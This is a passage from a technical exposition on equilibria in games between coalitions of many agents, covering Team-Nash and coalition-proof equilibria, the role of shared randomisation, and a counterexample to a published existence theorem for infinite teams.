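In an ordinary Nash equilibrium with every agent treated as a separate player, only one agent can deviate at a time, so a team might be stuck with a policy that all its members would like to abandon together. Subramanian and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player game in which players 1 and 2 form a team. Player 1 chooses the row (T or B), player 2 the column (L or R), and player 3 the matrix (I or II). Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3.

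| | I, L | I, R | II, L | II, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 5 |
| **B** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The four cells with positive payoffs are all Nash equilibria among the three individuals, because if any one player deviates, everybody gets 0. No other cell is an equilibrium.

Now suppose players 1 and 2 can deviate together. If player 3 chooses I, their best combination is (T, L), which gives them 3 each. This eliminates (B, R, I), where they get 1. If player 3 chooses II, their best combination is (B, L), which gives them 2 each and eliminates (T, R, II). In both cases the team gains only if both members switch together. The Team-Nash equilibria are therefore (T, L, I) and (B, L, II). Subramanian and colleagues print the second as (B, R, II), which must be a slip, since all three players get 0 there.

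Both Team-Nash equilibria are also ordinary Nash equilibria because teammates have the same payoff, so any change by one member that helps that member also helps the team. When agents bear their own costs, neither property implies the other. In the coalition that starts at position 2, the central player has no reason to abandon $a=-1$ but a lone agent does, and the reverse holds for $a=0$.

In the matrix game, a single player with four actions, TL, TR, BL and BR, can replace the team. Subramanian and colleagues point out that this no longer works when teammates have different information, for example when each agent sees only its own state. Their virtual players therefore choose decision rules instead of single actions.

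In team theory, a profile is "person-by-person optimal" if no member can improve the team's result alone. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2022), in *Nash Equilibria for Exchangeable Team against Team Games, their Mean Field Limit*, note that this guarantees only a local optimum, and that the gap from the global optimum is especially large in infinite teams. If the team's cost is an average over infinitely many members, no member can change it alone, so even a terrible policy is person-by-person optimal. They therefore require each team's policy to be the best of all its joint policies, given what the other teams do.

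### Different policies within one coalition

In the models of Shao and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues, all agents of a coalition share a policy, so a central player can't send one named half of its agents to site A and the other half to site B. The general definition of Team-Nash equilibrium is stricter because it also rules out profitable joint deviations in which teammates do different things.

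In a small coalition the restriction can matter a lot. Suppose two guards watch two doors, and an intruder tries one of the doors. If the guards share a policy and randomise independently, their best policy is to choose each door with probability 1/2. They then end up at the same door half of the time, so the intruder gets through with probability 1/4. If one guard always took door A and the other always took door B, the intruder would never get through. But when the intruder picks a door at random, neither guard can improve the result alone. If one guard always takes door A while the other still randomises, the intruder's chance is still 1/4. The guards benefit only from a deviation in which both change their policies, in different ways.

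Sanjari and colleagues warn of this problem in their existence proof. Even if every other team uses a policy that its members share, the remaining team's best response may require its members to behave differently from one another. For finite teams, Sanjari and colleagues therefore prove only that an exchangeable equilibrium exists, in which the joint probabilities of the members' actions stay the same if members swap places. The guards can achieve this by tossing one coin to decide who takes door A, so that each guard is equally likely to be at either door but they are never at the same one. For infinite teams, they obtain an equilibrium in which all members share a policy and randomise independently.

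Team size matters partly because it limits how negatively members' positions can be correlated. The two guards' positions have a correlation of −1. In an exchangeable team of $N$ members, the correlation between two members' positions can't be lower than $-1/(N-1)$, because the variance of the number of members at door A would otherwise be negative. With 100 members the limit is about −0.01, so they can hardly avoid one another systematically. Positive correlation is still possible in a large team, for example if everybody follows the same coin toss. De Finetti's theorem, which Sanjari and colleagues use, implies that an infinite exchangeable team behaves as if a random draw selected one policy and all members then followed it independently.

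Guan and colleagues prove a more concrete result for finite teams. Their reachability theorem concerns a team of $N$ agents who may all use different policies. For any such policies, there is a shared decision rule that would take an infinite team to almost the same next distribution. To construct the rule, one takes the agents who are currently in a given state and averages their probabilities for each action. For example, if 100 agents are at a site and 30 of them have orders to leave while 70 have orders to stay, the averaged rule tells every agent there to leave with probability 0.3. The error satisfies

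$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(M_{t+1},\mu_{t+1})\big]\;\le\;\frac{|X|}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here $M_{t+1}$ is the team's actual next distribution, $\mu_{t+1}$ is the next distribution that the averaged rule produces in an infinite team, and $|X|$ is the number of states. The distance $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares in each state. With two sites, $d$ is the absolute difference between the shares at A. The bound is then 10 percentage points for 100 agents and 1 percentage point for 10,000.

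The averaging works because agents in the same state who take the same action have the same chances of reaching each next state. The expected number of agents in each next state therefore depends only on the average action probabilities, not on which agent has which policy. The actual numbers fluctuate around these expectations, but the agents move independently, so the standard deviation of the share of agents in each state is at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$.

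This argument requires the agents to move independently. Suppose instead that the agents at a site toss one coin and then either all leave or all stay. Under the averaged rule, each agent leaves with probability one half, so an infinite team following it would split evenly, but the actual team never splits, however large it is. The theorem therefore covers agents with different policies, but not agents who randomise jointly.

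Similar distributions lead to similar payoffs only if payoffs vary continuously with the distribution. Suppose 100 agents receive a reward of 1 if exactly 50 of them are at site A, and nothing otherwise. A central player who can tell each agent where to go secures the reward every time. If the agents share a policy and randomise independently, their chance of getting the reward is at most 8%, and it falls as the team grows. If the agents instead lose the squared difference between one half and their share at A, their average loss under the best shared policy is only 0.0025. Guan and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to a change in the distributions, and they give an example of a discontinuous game in which the version with infinitely many agents is misleading.

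Their main concern is the opposing team. A team can choose to use a shared policy, but it can't control its opponent, and it may badly underestimate that opponent if it assumes they do the same. An intruder who made this assumption about the two guards would expect to get through a quarter of the time but might never succeed. The reachability theorem largely removes this worry for large teams in zero-sum games. Guan and colleagues use it to show that a strategy computed for infinite teams with shared policies performs almost as well as the best possible guarantee, even if the opposing agents all act differently.

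Subramanian and colleagues accept that a shared policy may be worse for a team, but justify it as simple, robust and fair. They add that their model can include agents of different types if the state records each agent's type. Similarly, if one guard's state includes the label "1" and the other's the label "2", the guards can share the policy "1 goes to door A, 2 goes to door B".

### Several coalitions together

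Suppose each of two coalitions can assign a share of its agents to work that costs the coalition something but benefits the other one twice as much. If the shares are $p_1$ and $p_2$, coalition $i$ receives

$$2p_j-p_i,$$

where $j$ is the other coalition. Whatever $p_j$ is, central player $i$ does best to choose $p_i=0$. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore $p_1=p_2=0$, with a payoff of 0 for both. If both switched to $p=1$, each would receive 1. A central player who made this switch alone would receive −1, so the equilibrium condition does not register the joint gain.

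The two traffic firms are in the same position. If they agreed to send only half their cars down the narrow road, each firm's average trip would take 45 minutes instead of 47.

Game theorists have stricter definitions that take such agreements into account. They call any set of players who might act together a "coalition". To keep the two meanings apart, this section uses "bloc" for a set of players, here central players, who deviate together. Aumann introduced one of the stricter definitions, strong equilibrium, in 1959 and used it in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960). A strong equilibrium is a profile from which no bloc can deviate so that all its members gain while everyone outside the bloc keeps the same policy.

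A bloc may consist of one player, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. It may also consist of all players, so no other profile can be better for everyone. In the example with payoffs $2p_j-p_i$, the only Nash equilibrium is $p_1=p_2=0$, but both players would do better at another profile, so the game has no strong equilibrium. This is common. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) describes having a strong equilibrium as an important but unusual property of a game. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, since the players can never both gain. Aumann notes that the strong equilibria of such a game are exactly its solutions in the ordinary sense, so the stricter definition would not change the equilibria of the two-site game.

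*On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures* (2019) proposes specifying in advance which sets of players can deviate together, which allows for conditions between these extremes. If only single players can deviate, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and if every set can, it is a strong equilibrium. "No coalition gains by deviating" is a much weaker statement in a mean-field type game than in Aumann's theory because it covers fewer sets. For example, two firms with 1,000 cars each have $2^{2000}-1$ nonempty sets of cars between them. Aumann's condition, applied to individual cars, would cover all of these sets. The mean-field type condition covers joint deviations by each firm's fleet, but none that involve cars from both firms.

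Strong equilibrium is arguably too demanding. If the two coalitions agreed on $p=1$, each would gain by breaking the agreement, since it would then receive 2 instead of 1. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, discuss a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, and argue that an agreement which would itself collapse is no reason to reject the equilibrium. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, had developed a definition for this situation, in which players can talk freely but can't make binding commitments. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) restates it step by step, starting with one player:

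- With one player, a policy is coalition-proof if it maximises that player's payoff.
- With more players, a profile is self-enforcing if the policies of every smaller bloc are coalition-proof in the game that remains when everybody else's policy stays fixed.
- A self-enforcing profile is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile gives every player more.

With two players, the smaller blocs are single players, so "self-enforcing" means "Nash equilibrium". A Nash equilibrium is then coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium is better for both players. The profile $p_1=p_2=0$ qualifies because it is the only Nash equilibrium, and so does the equilibrium between the traffic firms.

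With three players, the definition of coalition-proof equilibrium can rule out every Nash equilibrium. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, each player chooses heads or tails. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. In one Nash equilibrium, all players toss fair coins. The choices then match a quarter of the time, and players 1 and 2 each lose half a penny on average. If both chose heads instead, they would match player 3 half of the time and break even, and neither would want to leave this agreement. In the other two Nash equilibria, players 1 and 2 make the same choice and player 3 makes the opposite one, so players 1 and 2 can gain by switching together.

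This game does have an equilibrium if players 1 and 2 form a coalition from the start and can follow a common coin. They both choose heads or both choose tails, depending on the coin, player 3 randomises evenly, and everybody breaks even on average. But *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proves that some three-player games have no coalition-proof equilibrium, even in a version of the concept that allows correlated actions.

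Repetition can make cooperation between coalitions stable. In Aumann's model, the same players repeat a game infinitely often, and their payoff is the long-run average. He calls a profile of the single game acceptable if, for every bloc, the other players can prevent its members from all getting more than the profile gives them. The payoffs of acceptable profiles are exactly those of the strong equilibria in the repeated game. With payoffs $2p_j-p_i$, the profile $p_1=p_2=1$ is acceptable. If one coalition stops contributing, the other can stop too and hold it to an average of at most 0, and the two can't both get more than 1. This requires the central players to use policies that react to what happened earlier.

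### What holds agents to the coalition's policy?

A coalition's agreement to move from position 2 to position 1 is not self-enforcing, because each agent would rather let the others move. Subramanian and colleagues justify joint deviations by saying that teammates can enter into agreements before the game. These agreements have to be binding when agents care about their own costs, whereas Bernheim and colleagues assume that players can't bind themselves. Mean-field type games assume that agents follow the central player's policy. This assumption is easy to accept for a fleet of driverless cars, or when the "agents" are a mathematical description of one person's uncertain outcome, but it is less obvious for human drivers.

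Suppose each agent bore an equal share of the coalition's total cost instead of its own cost. An agent would then gain nothing by disobeying, but it would also lose very little. If one of 1,000 agents stays put, the average cost rises from 2 to about 2.001. In an infinite coalition, the average doesn't rise at all, so every agent is indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

Tolls provide a stronger incentive. Carmona and colleagues show how to change the costs of selfish agents so that they behave exactly as a planner would want. In the example, suppose each agent pays a toll of twice its final position. If the average position is 1, an agent chooses $a$ to minimise

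$$a^2+1+2(2+a),$$

and the best choice is $a=-1$, as in the coalition's optimum. The toll equals the harm an agent does to everybody else, because at an average position of 1, moving one agent up by a small amount $\delta$ raises the total cost of all agents by $2\delta$. An agent who moves pays a toll of 2 and one who stays put pays 4. If the central player returns 2 to everybody, agents who move still pay 2 overall, while a lone agent who stays put now pays 3 instead of 1.

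Agents may also cooperate without tolls. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, cite Elinor Ostrom's empirical studies, which suggest that local governance and mutual restraint often prevent people from exhausting a shared resource such as a fishing ground. In one of their models every agent is partly altruistic. A special case, which Carmona and colleagues introduced, has a parameter $\lambda$ for selfishness. Applied to the example, an agent minimises

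$$a^2+\lambda m^2+(1-\lambda)(2+a)^2,$$

where $m$ is the average position, which the agent takes as fixed. The last term is what the agent would pay if everybody copied its move. With $\lambda=0$ the agents reach the coalition's optimum, and with $\lambda=1$ nobody moves. With $\lambda=1/2$ they move by $-2/3$ and pay 2.22 each, so half-hearted altruism achieves most of the possible saving.

In their other model, some agents are fully cooperative, the rest are selfish, and each group reacts to the other. Suppose half of the agents in the example are selfish and stay put, while the other half choose the move that minimises their own average cost. The cooperative agents then move by −0.8 instead of −1, because part of the benefit goes to the selfish agents. Each cooperative agent has a cost of 3.20 and each selfish agent has a cost of 2.56, both lower than the cost of 4 that everybody would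 have if nobody cooperated.

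## When does a one-shot game have an equilibrium, and when does it have none?

In a one-shot game, each central player acts once, at the same time as the others. If its coalition is infinite, the central player chooses what share of its agents takes each action. The standard existence theorem covers many such games, including the one between the two traffic firms. It doesn't cover the two-site game, which has no equilibrium unless the evading central player can use a coin toss to choose its whole coalition's action.

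### The fixed-point theorem

A central player's best-response set contains all its best responses to the other players' choices. Replacing each player's choice in a profile with that player's best-response set defines a map from profiles to sets of profiles. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a fixed point of this map, meaning that it belongs to its own image.

Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 that a map of this kind has a fixed point if the profiles form a compact convex set, every image is non-empty and convex, and limits of best responses are again best responses. In 1952 Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan published results that turn these requirements into conditions on the game itself. Glicksberg and Fan also extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, which matters when agents can choose among infinitely many actions. The resulting theorem guarantees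 an equilibrium if every player's choice set is compact and convex, and every player's payoff is continuous in all the choices and quasi-concave in that player's own choice. Quasi-concave means that a mixture of two choices never has a lower payoff than the worse of the two.

| Condition | What it ensures | A game that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Compact choice sets | a best response exists | a player may choose any $p$ below 1 and receives $p$ |
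| Continuous payoffs | a best response exists, and limits of best responses are best responses | a player receives $p$ if $p<1$, but nothing at $p=1$ |
| Convex choice sets | players can choose mixtures | the evader and the pursuer in the matrix game, without mixed strategies |
| Quasi-concave payoffs | best-response sets are convex | the two-site game |

The last condition, quasi-concavity, makes the set of best responses convex. If two choices are both best responses, any mixture of them gives a payoff at least as high as the worse of the two. Since both give the maximum payoff, the mixture does too, so it is also a best response.

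In a game between infinite coalitions with finitely many actions, the first and third conditions always hold. An equal mixture of "everybody goes to A" and "everybody goes to B" is "half of the coalition goes to each site", which the central player can also choose. Payoffs are usually continuous too, so existence usually depends on quasi-concavity.

The traffic firms satisfy it. Firm 1's payoff is the negative of its average travel time, $s_1(s_1+s_2)/2+1-s_1$. The travel time is convex in $s_1$, so the payoff is concave and therefore quasi-concave. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium even without computing $s_1=s_2=2/3$. In 1965 J. B. Rosen added a condition under which the equilibrium is also unique. It holds here because a firm's marginal travel time responds twice as strongly to its own share as to its rival's.

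### How a coalition's own distribution can break the theorem

In Nash's original setting, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities. A mixture therefore gives the weighted average of its components' payoffs, so quasi-concavity is automatic. A mean-field type payoff may also contain a term that depends on the coalition's own distribution, and this term can make a mixture's payoff higher or lower than that average.

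Mixing helps a coalition facing congestion, because spreading out reduces the congestion it suffers, but hurts when there is a bonus for gathering in one place. A dislike of variance also penalises mixing, since a mixture of two different certain payments has positive variance. A player who cares only about keeping variance low therefore prefers either payment to the mixture, which violates quasi-concavity.

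A convex payoff can still satisfy the theorem's conditions. The payoff $p^2$ is convex, but it increases from $p=0$ to $p=1$, so a mixture never gives a lower payoff than the worse of its components. The conditions fail when a payoff dips in the middle, as $(p-q)^2$ does whenever $q$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Even then an equilibrium may exist, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If both central players received $(p-q)^2$, sending the two crowds to opposite sites would be an equilibrium, because each player would get 1, the highest possible payoff.

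### Why the two-site game has no equilibrium

In the actual two-site game, the pursuing central player receives $-(p-q)^2$, which is concave in $q$. The pursuer's payoff therefore satisfies the theorem's conditions, and only the evader's violates them.

Suppose $(p,q)$ were an equilibrium. The pursuer can always match the evaders by setting $q=p$, so the evader must receive 0. But the evader can always get at least 1/4 by sending everybody to the site with fewer pursuers, because at least half of the pursuers are at the other site. This contradiction shows that the game has no equilibrium.

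Exploitability, the sum of the players' gains from their best deviations, shows how far the game is from having an equilibrium. Here it equals $\max(q,1-q)^2$, the evader's best payoff against $q$, because the pursuer's best choice always leads to 0. The evader does best at $p=0$ or $p=1$, because the payoff is convex in $p$ and so is largest at an endpoint. Exploitability is smallest at $q=1/2$, where it is 1/4, so one of the players can always gain at least 1/8. The game therefore doesn't have an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/8 either.

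One can also compare the game's lower and upper values. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* links their equality to the existence of an equilibrium between two teams. If the evader commits first, the pursuer matches it, and the evader gets 0. If the pursuer commits first, its best choice is an even split, which limits the evader to 1/4. The values differ, so there is no equilibrium.

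A plot of both players' best responses, with $p$ on one axis and $q$ on the other, shows where Kakutani's argument fails. The pursuer's best responses form the diagonal $q=p$. The evader chooses $p=1$ when $q$ is below 1/2 and $p=0$ when it is above. At $q=1/2$, both $p=0$ and $p=1$ are best responses but nothing between them is, so the evader's graph jumps across the diagonal without touching it. If the evader's best-response set at $q=1/2$ were convex, it would include $p=1/2$, and the graphs would meet there.

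### One coin for the whole coalition

Now let the evading central player toss a fair coin and send everybody to A on heads and everybody to B on tails. If a share $q$ of the pursuers goes to A, the evader's expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12(1-q)^2+\tfrac12 q^2=\tfrac14+\big(q-\tfrac12\big)^2 .$$

The pursuer does best to split evenly, which limits the evader's payoff to 1/4. Against an even split, any share $p$ gives the evader $(p-1/2)^2$, which is at most 1/4, so the evader can't do better than the coin flip. The two policies therefore form an equilibrium, and the value of the game is 1/4.

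This is common randomisation, since one random signal directs the whole coalition. Under private randomisation, each evader instead tosses its own coin. An individual evader can't tell the two apart, because it goes to A with probability one half in both cases. But if a million evaders toss separate coins, almost exactly half of them end up at each site. The pursuer can match that distribution, so the evaders get practically nothing.

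The equilibrium is unique. Let the share of evaders at A have mean $m$ and variance $v$, and let the share of pursuers there have mean $n$ and variance $w$. The coins of the two central players are independent, so the evader's expected payoff is

$$(m-n)^2+v+w .$$

The pursuer wants $w=0$ and $n=m$, so it gains nothing from a coin of its own. The evader wants as much variance as possible. For a given mean $m$, the largest variance is $m(1-m)$, which it achieves only by keeping all its agents together. Its payoff is then $m(1-2n)+n^2+w$, which is linear in $m$. If $n$ is below 1/2, the evader chooses $m=1$, and if $n$ is above 1/2, it chooses $m=0$. Neither choice is consistent with $n=m$, so both means must be 1/2.

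The coin fills the gap in the graph of the evader's best response. At $q=1/2$, the evader is indifferent among all mixtures of "everybody to A" and "everybody to B", so its average share $m$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and the graph now crosses the diagonal.

The same method works for every continuous game with compact choice sets. By Glicksberg's theorem, such a game has an equilibrium if each player may choose at random, even if the payoffs are not quasi-concave. The randomised game meets the conditions of the fixed-point theorem because the probability distributions over a compact set form a compact convex set, and expected payoffs are linear in these probabilities. In a mean-field type game, the choice is already a distribution of agents, so the central player has to draw a distribution at random. The common signal in the model of Lambrecht and Laurière makes this possible.

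The coin helps the evader only if the pursuer can't see it. If the pursuer saw how the coin landed before acting, it would send everybody to the right site and the evader would be back to 0. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* therefore describes a source of randomness that all members of one team can observe and no member of the other team can.

A coin is also useless in a zero-sum game that already has an equilibrium. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) proves this for randomness that is independent of the state of the world. In such a game, each team has a policy that guarantees it the value of the game against every policy of the opponent, and therefore against every random choice among those policies. A coin does help in the two-site game, where without coins the evader can guarantee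 itself only 0, while the pursuer can hold it to 1/4. The evader's coin raises its guarantee to 1/4. A signal that depends on the state of the world gives a team information, and the same paper finds that the team receiving it does better.

### Finite coalitions

Recall that if both coalitions are finite and their agents randomise privately, the evader expects

$$(p-q)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{N_1}+\frac{q(1-q)}{N_2}.$$

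The coefficient of $p^2$ is $1-1/N_1$. With one evader it is zero, so the payoff is linear in $p$, as in Nash's theorem. The point $p=q=1/2$ is then an equilibrium, because at $q=1/2$ the evader is indifferent between the sites, and at $p=1/2$ no other $q$ is better for the pursuing coalition, whatever its size. The evader receives $1/4+1/(4N_2)$, which is 1/2 against one pursuer, as in the matrix game, and 0.2525 against a hundred.

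With two or more evaders, the payoff is strictly convex in $p$, so the evading central player's best response is always to send all the evaders to the same site. If they all go to A, the pursuing central player's only best response is to send all the pursuers to A, and the evading player would then switch to B. No pair $(p,q)$ is therefore an equilibrium, however many pursuers there are.

The smallest possible exploitability turns out to depend only on the number of evaders. Whatever $q$ is, the better of $p=0$ and $p=1$ gives the evader at least $1/4+1/(4N_2)$. Whatever $p$ is, the pursuer can choose $q=p$, which limits the evader to $p(1-p)(1/N_1+1/N_2)$, at most $1/(4N_1)+1/(4N_2)$. Subtracting the second bound from the first shows that exploitability is at least

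$$\frac14\Big(1-\frac1{N_1}\Big),$$

and the profile $p=q=1/2$ has exactly this exploitability.

| Number of evaders | Smallest exploitability with private randomisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 0.2475 |
| infinitely many | 0.25 |

A coalition of one evader doesn't need a common coin, because its only member's private coin already randomizes for the whole coalition. As the coalition grows, its members' private coins average out more, and it loses more by not having a common coin.

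Giving each evader a different policy doesn't create an equilibrium. Suppose the evaders go to A with different probabilities whose average is $p$. The variance of the share of evaders at A is then at most $p(1-p)/N_1$, the variance under a shared policy. The evading central player still does best to send everybody to one site, and the same cycle follows.

With common randomisation, finite coalitions have an equilibrium too. The evaders all follow the same fair coin flip. An even number of pursuers splits in half, for example by drawing lots, and the value is 1/4. If the number is odd, the pursuing central player flips a fair coin to decide which site gets the extra pursuer, and the value is $1/4+1/(4N_2^2)$, or about 0.278 with three pursuers.

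### Existence theorems for teams

The same difficulty arises in games between small teams, even when no player's payoff depends on a distribution. In the game of Moreno and Wooders from the previous section, players 1 and 2 win if all three players choose the same side of a coin and lose otherwise. Suppose players 1 and 2 form a team whose members can randomise only privately. If player 3 tosses a fair coin, the team can win with probability 1/2 by agreeing on a side. But if the team has to commit first, it can guarantee a winning probability of at most 1/4, since player 3 can pick whichever side the two are less likely to choose together. Because these two probabilities differ, the game has no equilibrium unless the team has a common coin.

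Here the payoffs are linear in the probabilities of the team's joint choices, and the missing condition is convexity of the choice set. "Both heads" and "both tails" are private policies, but the half-and-half mixture of the two is not, because team members who randomize separately would sometimes choose differently. A 2007 paper by Venkat Anantharam and Vivek Borkar on common randomness in distributed control gave an early example of a team game without an equilibrium. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022), trace such failures to the set of team policies not being convex. They restore convexity by letting the members of each team share a random signal, independent of the other team's signal, and prove that a zero-sum game between two teams then has an equilibrium under suitable conditions.

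Sanjari and colleagues prove a similar theorem for any finite number of finite teams, whose interests need not be opposed. The theorem requires compact action sets, continuous and bounded costs, and a joint distribution of the members' observations that has a bounded density relative to independent observations. The density condition fails if two members read the same thermometer without error and it can show a continuum of temperatures, because all the probability lies on the line where the readings agree. When the condition holds, one can treat the observations as independent and adjust the costs to compensate. For zero-sum games, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel need such a density condition only within each team.

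The proof treats a team's policy as a probability distribution over combinations of its members' policies. These distributions form a compact convex set, and the expected cost is linear in them. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium, in which the members may need both common and private randomness.

If the members of each team are interchangeable, one of these equilibria is exchangeable. To prove this, Sanjari and colleagues first find a profile from which no team can gain by switching to another exchangeable policy. They then use averaging to show that no team can gain by switching to any other policy either. For any deviation, they reassign the roles among the team's members in every possible order. Each reassignment has the same cost, because the members are interchangeable and the other team's policy is exchangeable. The average of all the reassignments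 is an exchangeable policy with that same cost, and the first step already showed that switching to an exchangeable policy gains nothing. For the two guards with fixed doors, this averaging produces the coin flip that decides who takes door A.

Sanjari and colleagues note that, in practice, someone has to provide the common signal from outside, and that the theorem puts no limit on how complicated the signal's distribution may be. They therefore look for a way to do without the signal in large teams.

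### The claim that infinite teams need no common coin

Sanjari and colleagues claim an equilibrium for infinite teams with shared policies and independent randomisation. They conclude that common randomness matters in small teams but not in large ones. The opposite holds in the two-site game, where infinitely many evaders need common randomness but a single evader does not.

The hypotheses of their theorem allow the two-site game. The game fits their setting if the evaders' cost is $1-(p-q)^2$, which is never negative, and the pursuers' cost is $(p-q)^2$.

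| Hypothesis of the theorem | Two-site game |
|---|---|
| Each agent's action set is compact | the set consists of two points, A and B |
| Costs are continuous in an agent's action and in the teams' averages | both costs are polynomials in $p$ and $q$ |
| Members of a team are interchangeable | only the shares at A matter |
| Observations satisfy independence and density conditions | agents observe nothing |
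| The teams grow at comparable rates | both can have the same size |

If the agents of each team share a policy and randomise independently, the two teams' shares at A settle at fixed numbers $p$ and $q$, and no pair $(p, q)$ is an equilibrium. The two-site game is therefore a counterexample to the theorem as stated in the 2022 preprint.

The error is in the first step of the proof. Sanjari and colleagues observe that privately randomised policies for a whole team don't form a convex set, so they describe each infinite team by one representative agent, whose probability distributions over actions do form a convex set. But an equal mixture of "go to A" and "go to B" for the representative agent now means that half the crowd goes to each site, not that the whole crowd goes to one site chosen by a coin toss. The set of choices is convex, but the team's cost may not be quasi-convex (the equivalent,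 for costs, of a quasi-concave payoff) on that set.

The proof avoids this obstacle by using a different best response. The representative agent chooses the policy that minimises its cost while the distributions of both teams, including its own team's, stay fixed. Each distribution must then be the one that the chosen policy produces. These are the two conditions for a mean-field game, not for a game between central players, where a team that deviates also changes its own distribution.

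In the two-site game, an evader's cost depends on $p$ and $q$ but not on its own action. With both shares fixed, every action is a best response, so every pair $(p,q)$ passes the test, although none is an equilibrium between the central players. The step also fails in games that do have an equilibrium. For the coalition that starts at position 2, it selects the selfish agents' choice, $a=0$, instead of the central player's optimum, $a=-1$. (One can restrict the moves to a compact interval and add a second coalition that has nothing at stake, so that the theorem applies.)

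The second step of the proof concerns a team's best response to a fixed opponent and builds on a result for single teams. *Independently randomized symmetric policies are optimal for exchangeable stochastic teams* (Sanjari, Saldı and Yüksel, 2020) showed that an infinite team of interchangeable members can use one shared policy with independent randomisation without doing worse. The reason is de Finetti's theorem, by which any exchangeable policy of an infinite team amounts to a random draw among shared policies. Against a fixed opponent, the expected cost of such a draw is an average over the policies it might select, so at least one of them does at least as well as the draw.

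The two-site game is consistent with this result. Against pursuers who split evenly, "everybody to A" gives the evaders 1/4, the same as the coin does. The coin keeps the pursuers from matching the evaders, but it doesn't improve the evaders' payoff against a fixed opponent. In an equilibrium, each policy must be a best response and must also leave the other side without a profitable deviation. A result about one team facing a fixed opponent covers only the first condition.

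Sanjari, Saldı and Yüksel repeat the claim in the abstract of the journal version, *Nash equilibria for exchangeable team-against-team games* (2024), without mentioning a condition that would exclude the two-site game. A correct theorem needs such a condition. The theorem for finite teams doesn't have this gap, because the best responses in its proof are taken over the whole team's policy. The preprint's theorem for infinite teams over several periods uses the same argument as the one-shot version, so it has the same gap.

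Guan and colleagues also find that an equilibrium may not exist in their zero-sum games between large teams. They attribute this to their finite sets of states and actions, in contrast to the continuous sets of Sanjari and colleagues. In one-shot games, however, an equilibrium can also fail to exist with continuous sets. Suppose the agents could stand anywhere on a road from 0 to 1, and the evader received the squared difference between the two crowds' average positions. These averages could again be any numbers between 0 and 1, and the proof for the two-site game would apply without change. Guan and colleagues therefore compute the lower and upper values and the policies that secure them. In the two-site game, the pursuer's policy is to split evenly, which is also its equilibrium policy when the evader has a coin. For the evader, the computation shows only that it can't guarantee more than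 0 without a coin.

### When private randomisation is enough

The fixed-point theorem gives conditions under which the claim holds for a one-shot game between infinite coalitions whose agents observe nothing. If action sets are compact, and each coalition's payoff is continuous in all the coalitions' action distributions and quasi-concave in its own, then there is an equilibrium in which the agents of each coalition share a policy and randomise privately. Without quasi-concavity, an equilibrium still exists by Glicksberg's theorem, but each coalition's central player may need to randomise using a signal shared by all its agents.

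Quasi-concavity holds if an agent's reward depends on its own action and the other coalitions' distributions but not on its own coalition's distribution, because the average reward is then linear in that distribution. It also holds for the traffic firms, whose cars slow each other down.

A small change to the two-site game shows how much congestion it takes. Suppose each evader pays a crowding cost of $c$ times the share of evaders at its site. The average cost is $c\,[p^2+(1-p)^2]$, so the evading central player receives

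$$(p-q)^2-c\,\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big],$$

while the pursuer still receives $-(p-q)^2$. The coefficient of $p^2$ is now $1-2c$. If $c$ is below 1/2, the evader's payoff is strictly convex in $p$, its best response is again to send everybody to one site, and the pursuer follows. The evader then gains by switching sites, since the crowding cost is the same at both, and there is no equilibrium.

If $c$ is at least 1/2, the payoff is concave and the theorem applies. The equilibrium is $p=q=1/2$, and neither side needs a common coin. The evaders are willing to spread out even though the pursuers can match them, because by staying together they would lose more to crowding than they could gain by avoiding the pursuers. At $c=1/2$, the crowding cost is $1/2-p(1-p)$. Subtracting it from the evader's payoff adds, up to a constant, the variance term $p(1-p)$ that makes an equilibrium possible for a single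 evader.

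## What changes when policies react to the population distributions?

In a game with several stages, a central player can give its coalition either an open-loop policy $\pi_t(a\mid x)$, which depends only on the current stage and the agent's own state, or a population-dependent policy $\pi_t(a\mid x,\mu)$, which also depends on the current state distributions of all the coalitions. With infinitely many agents in each coalition and no shared shocks, both kinds of policy can produce the same distributions, but only a population-dependent policy lets a coalition respond when a rival deviates.

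### The same path, different answers to a deviation

Suppose all central players use population-dependent policies. The distributions then follow a path $\mu_0,\mu_1,\dots$ that anyone who knows the policies can compute in advance. Each central player could insert this path into its policy and obtain an open-loop policy,

$$\hat\pi_t(a\mid x)=\pi_t(a\mid x,\mu_t).$$

If they all do this, every agent uses the same probabilities as before, and the distributions don't change.

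If one central player's deviation takes its coalition off the predicted path, a rival with a population-dependent policy adjusts its own coalition's behaviour, while a rival with an open-loop policy carries on as planned. Guan and colleagues see this as a main difference from mean-field games, where a single deviating agent doesn't move the distributions, so one can compute their path beforehand. In a game between large teams, each strategy of the opponent can lead to a different path, and a team needs feedback on the distributions to respond well.

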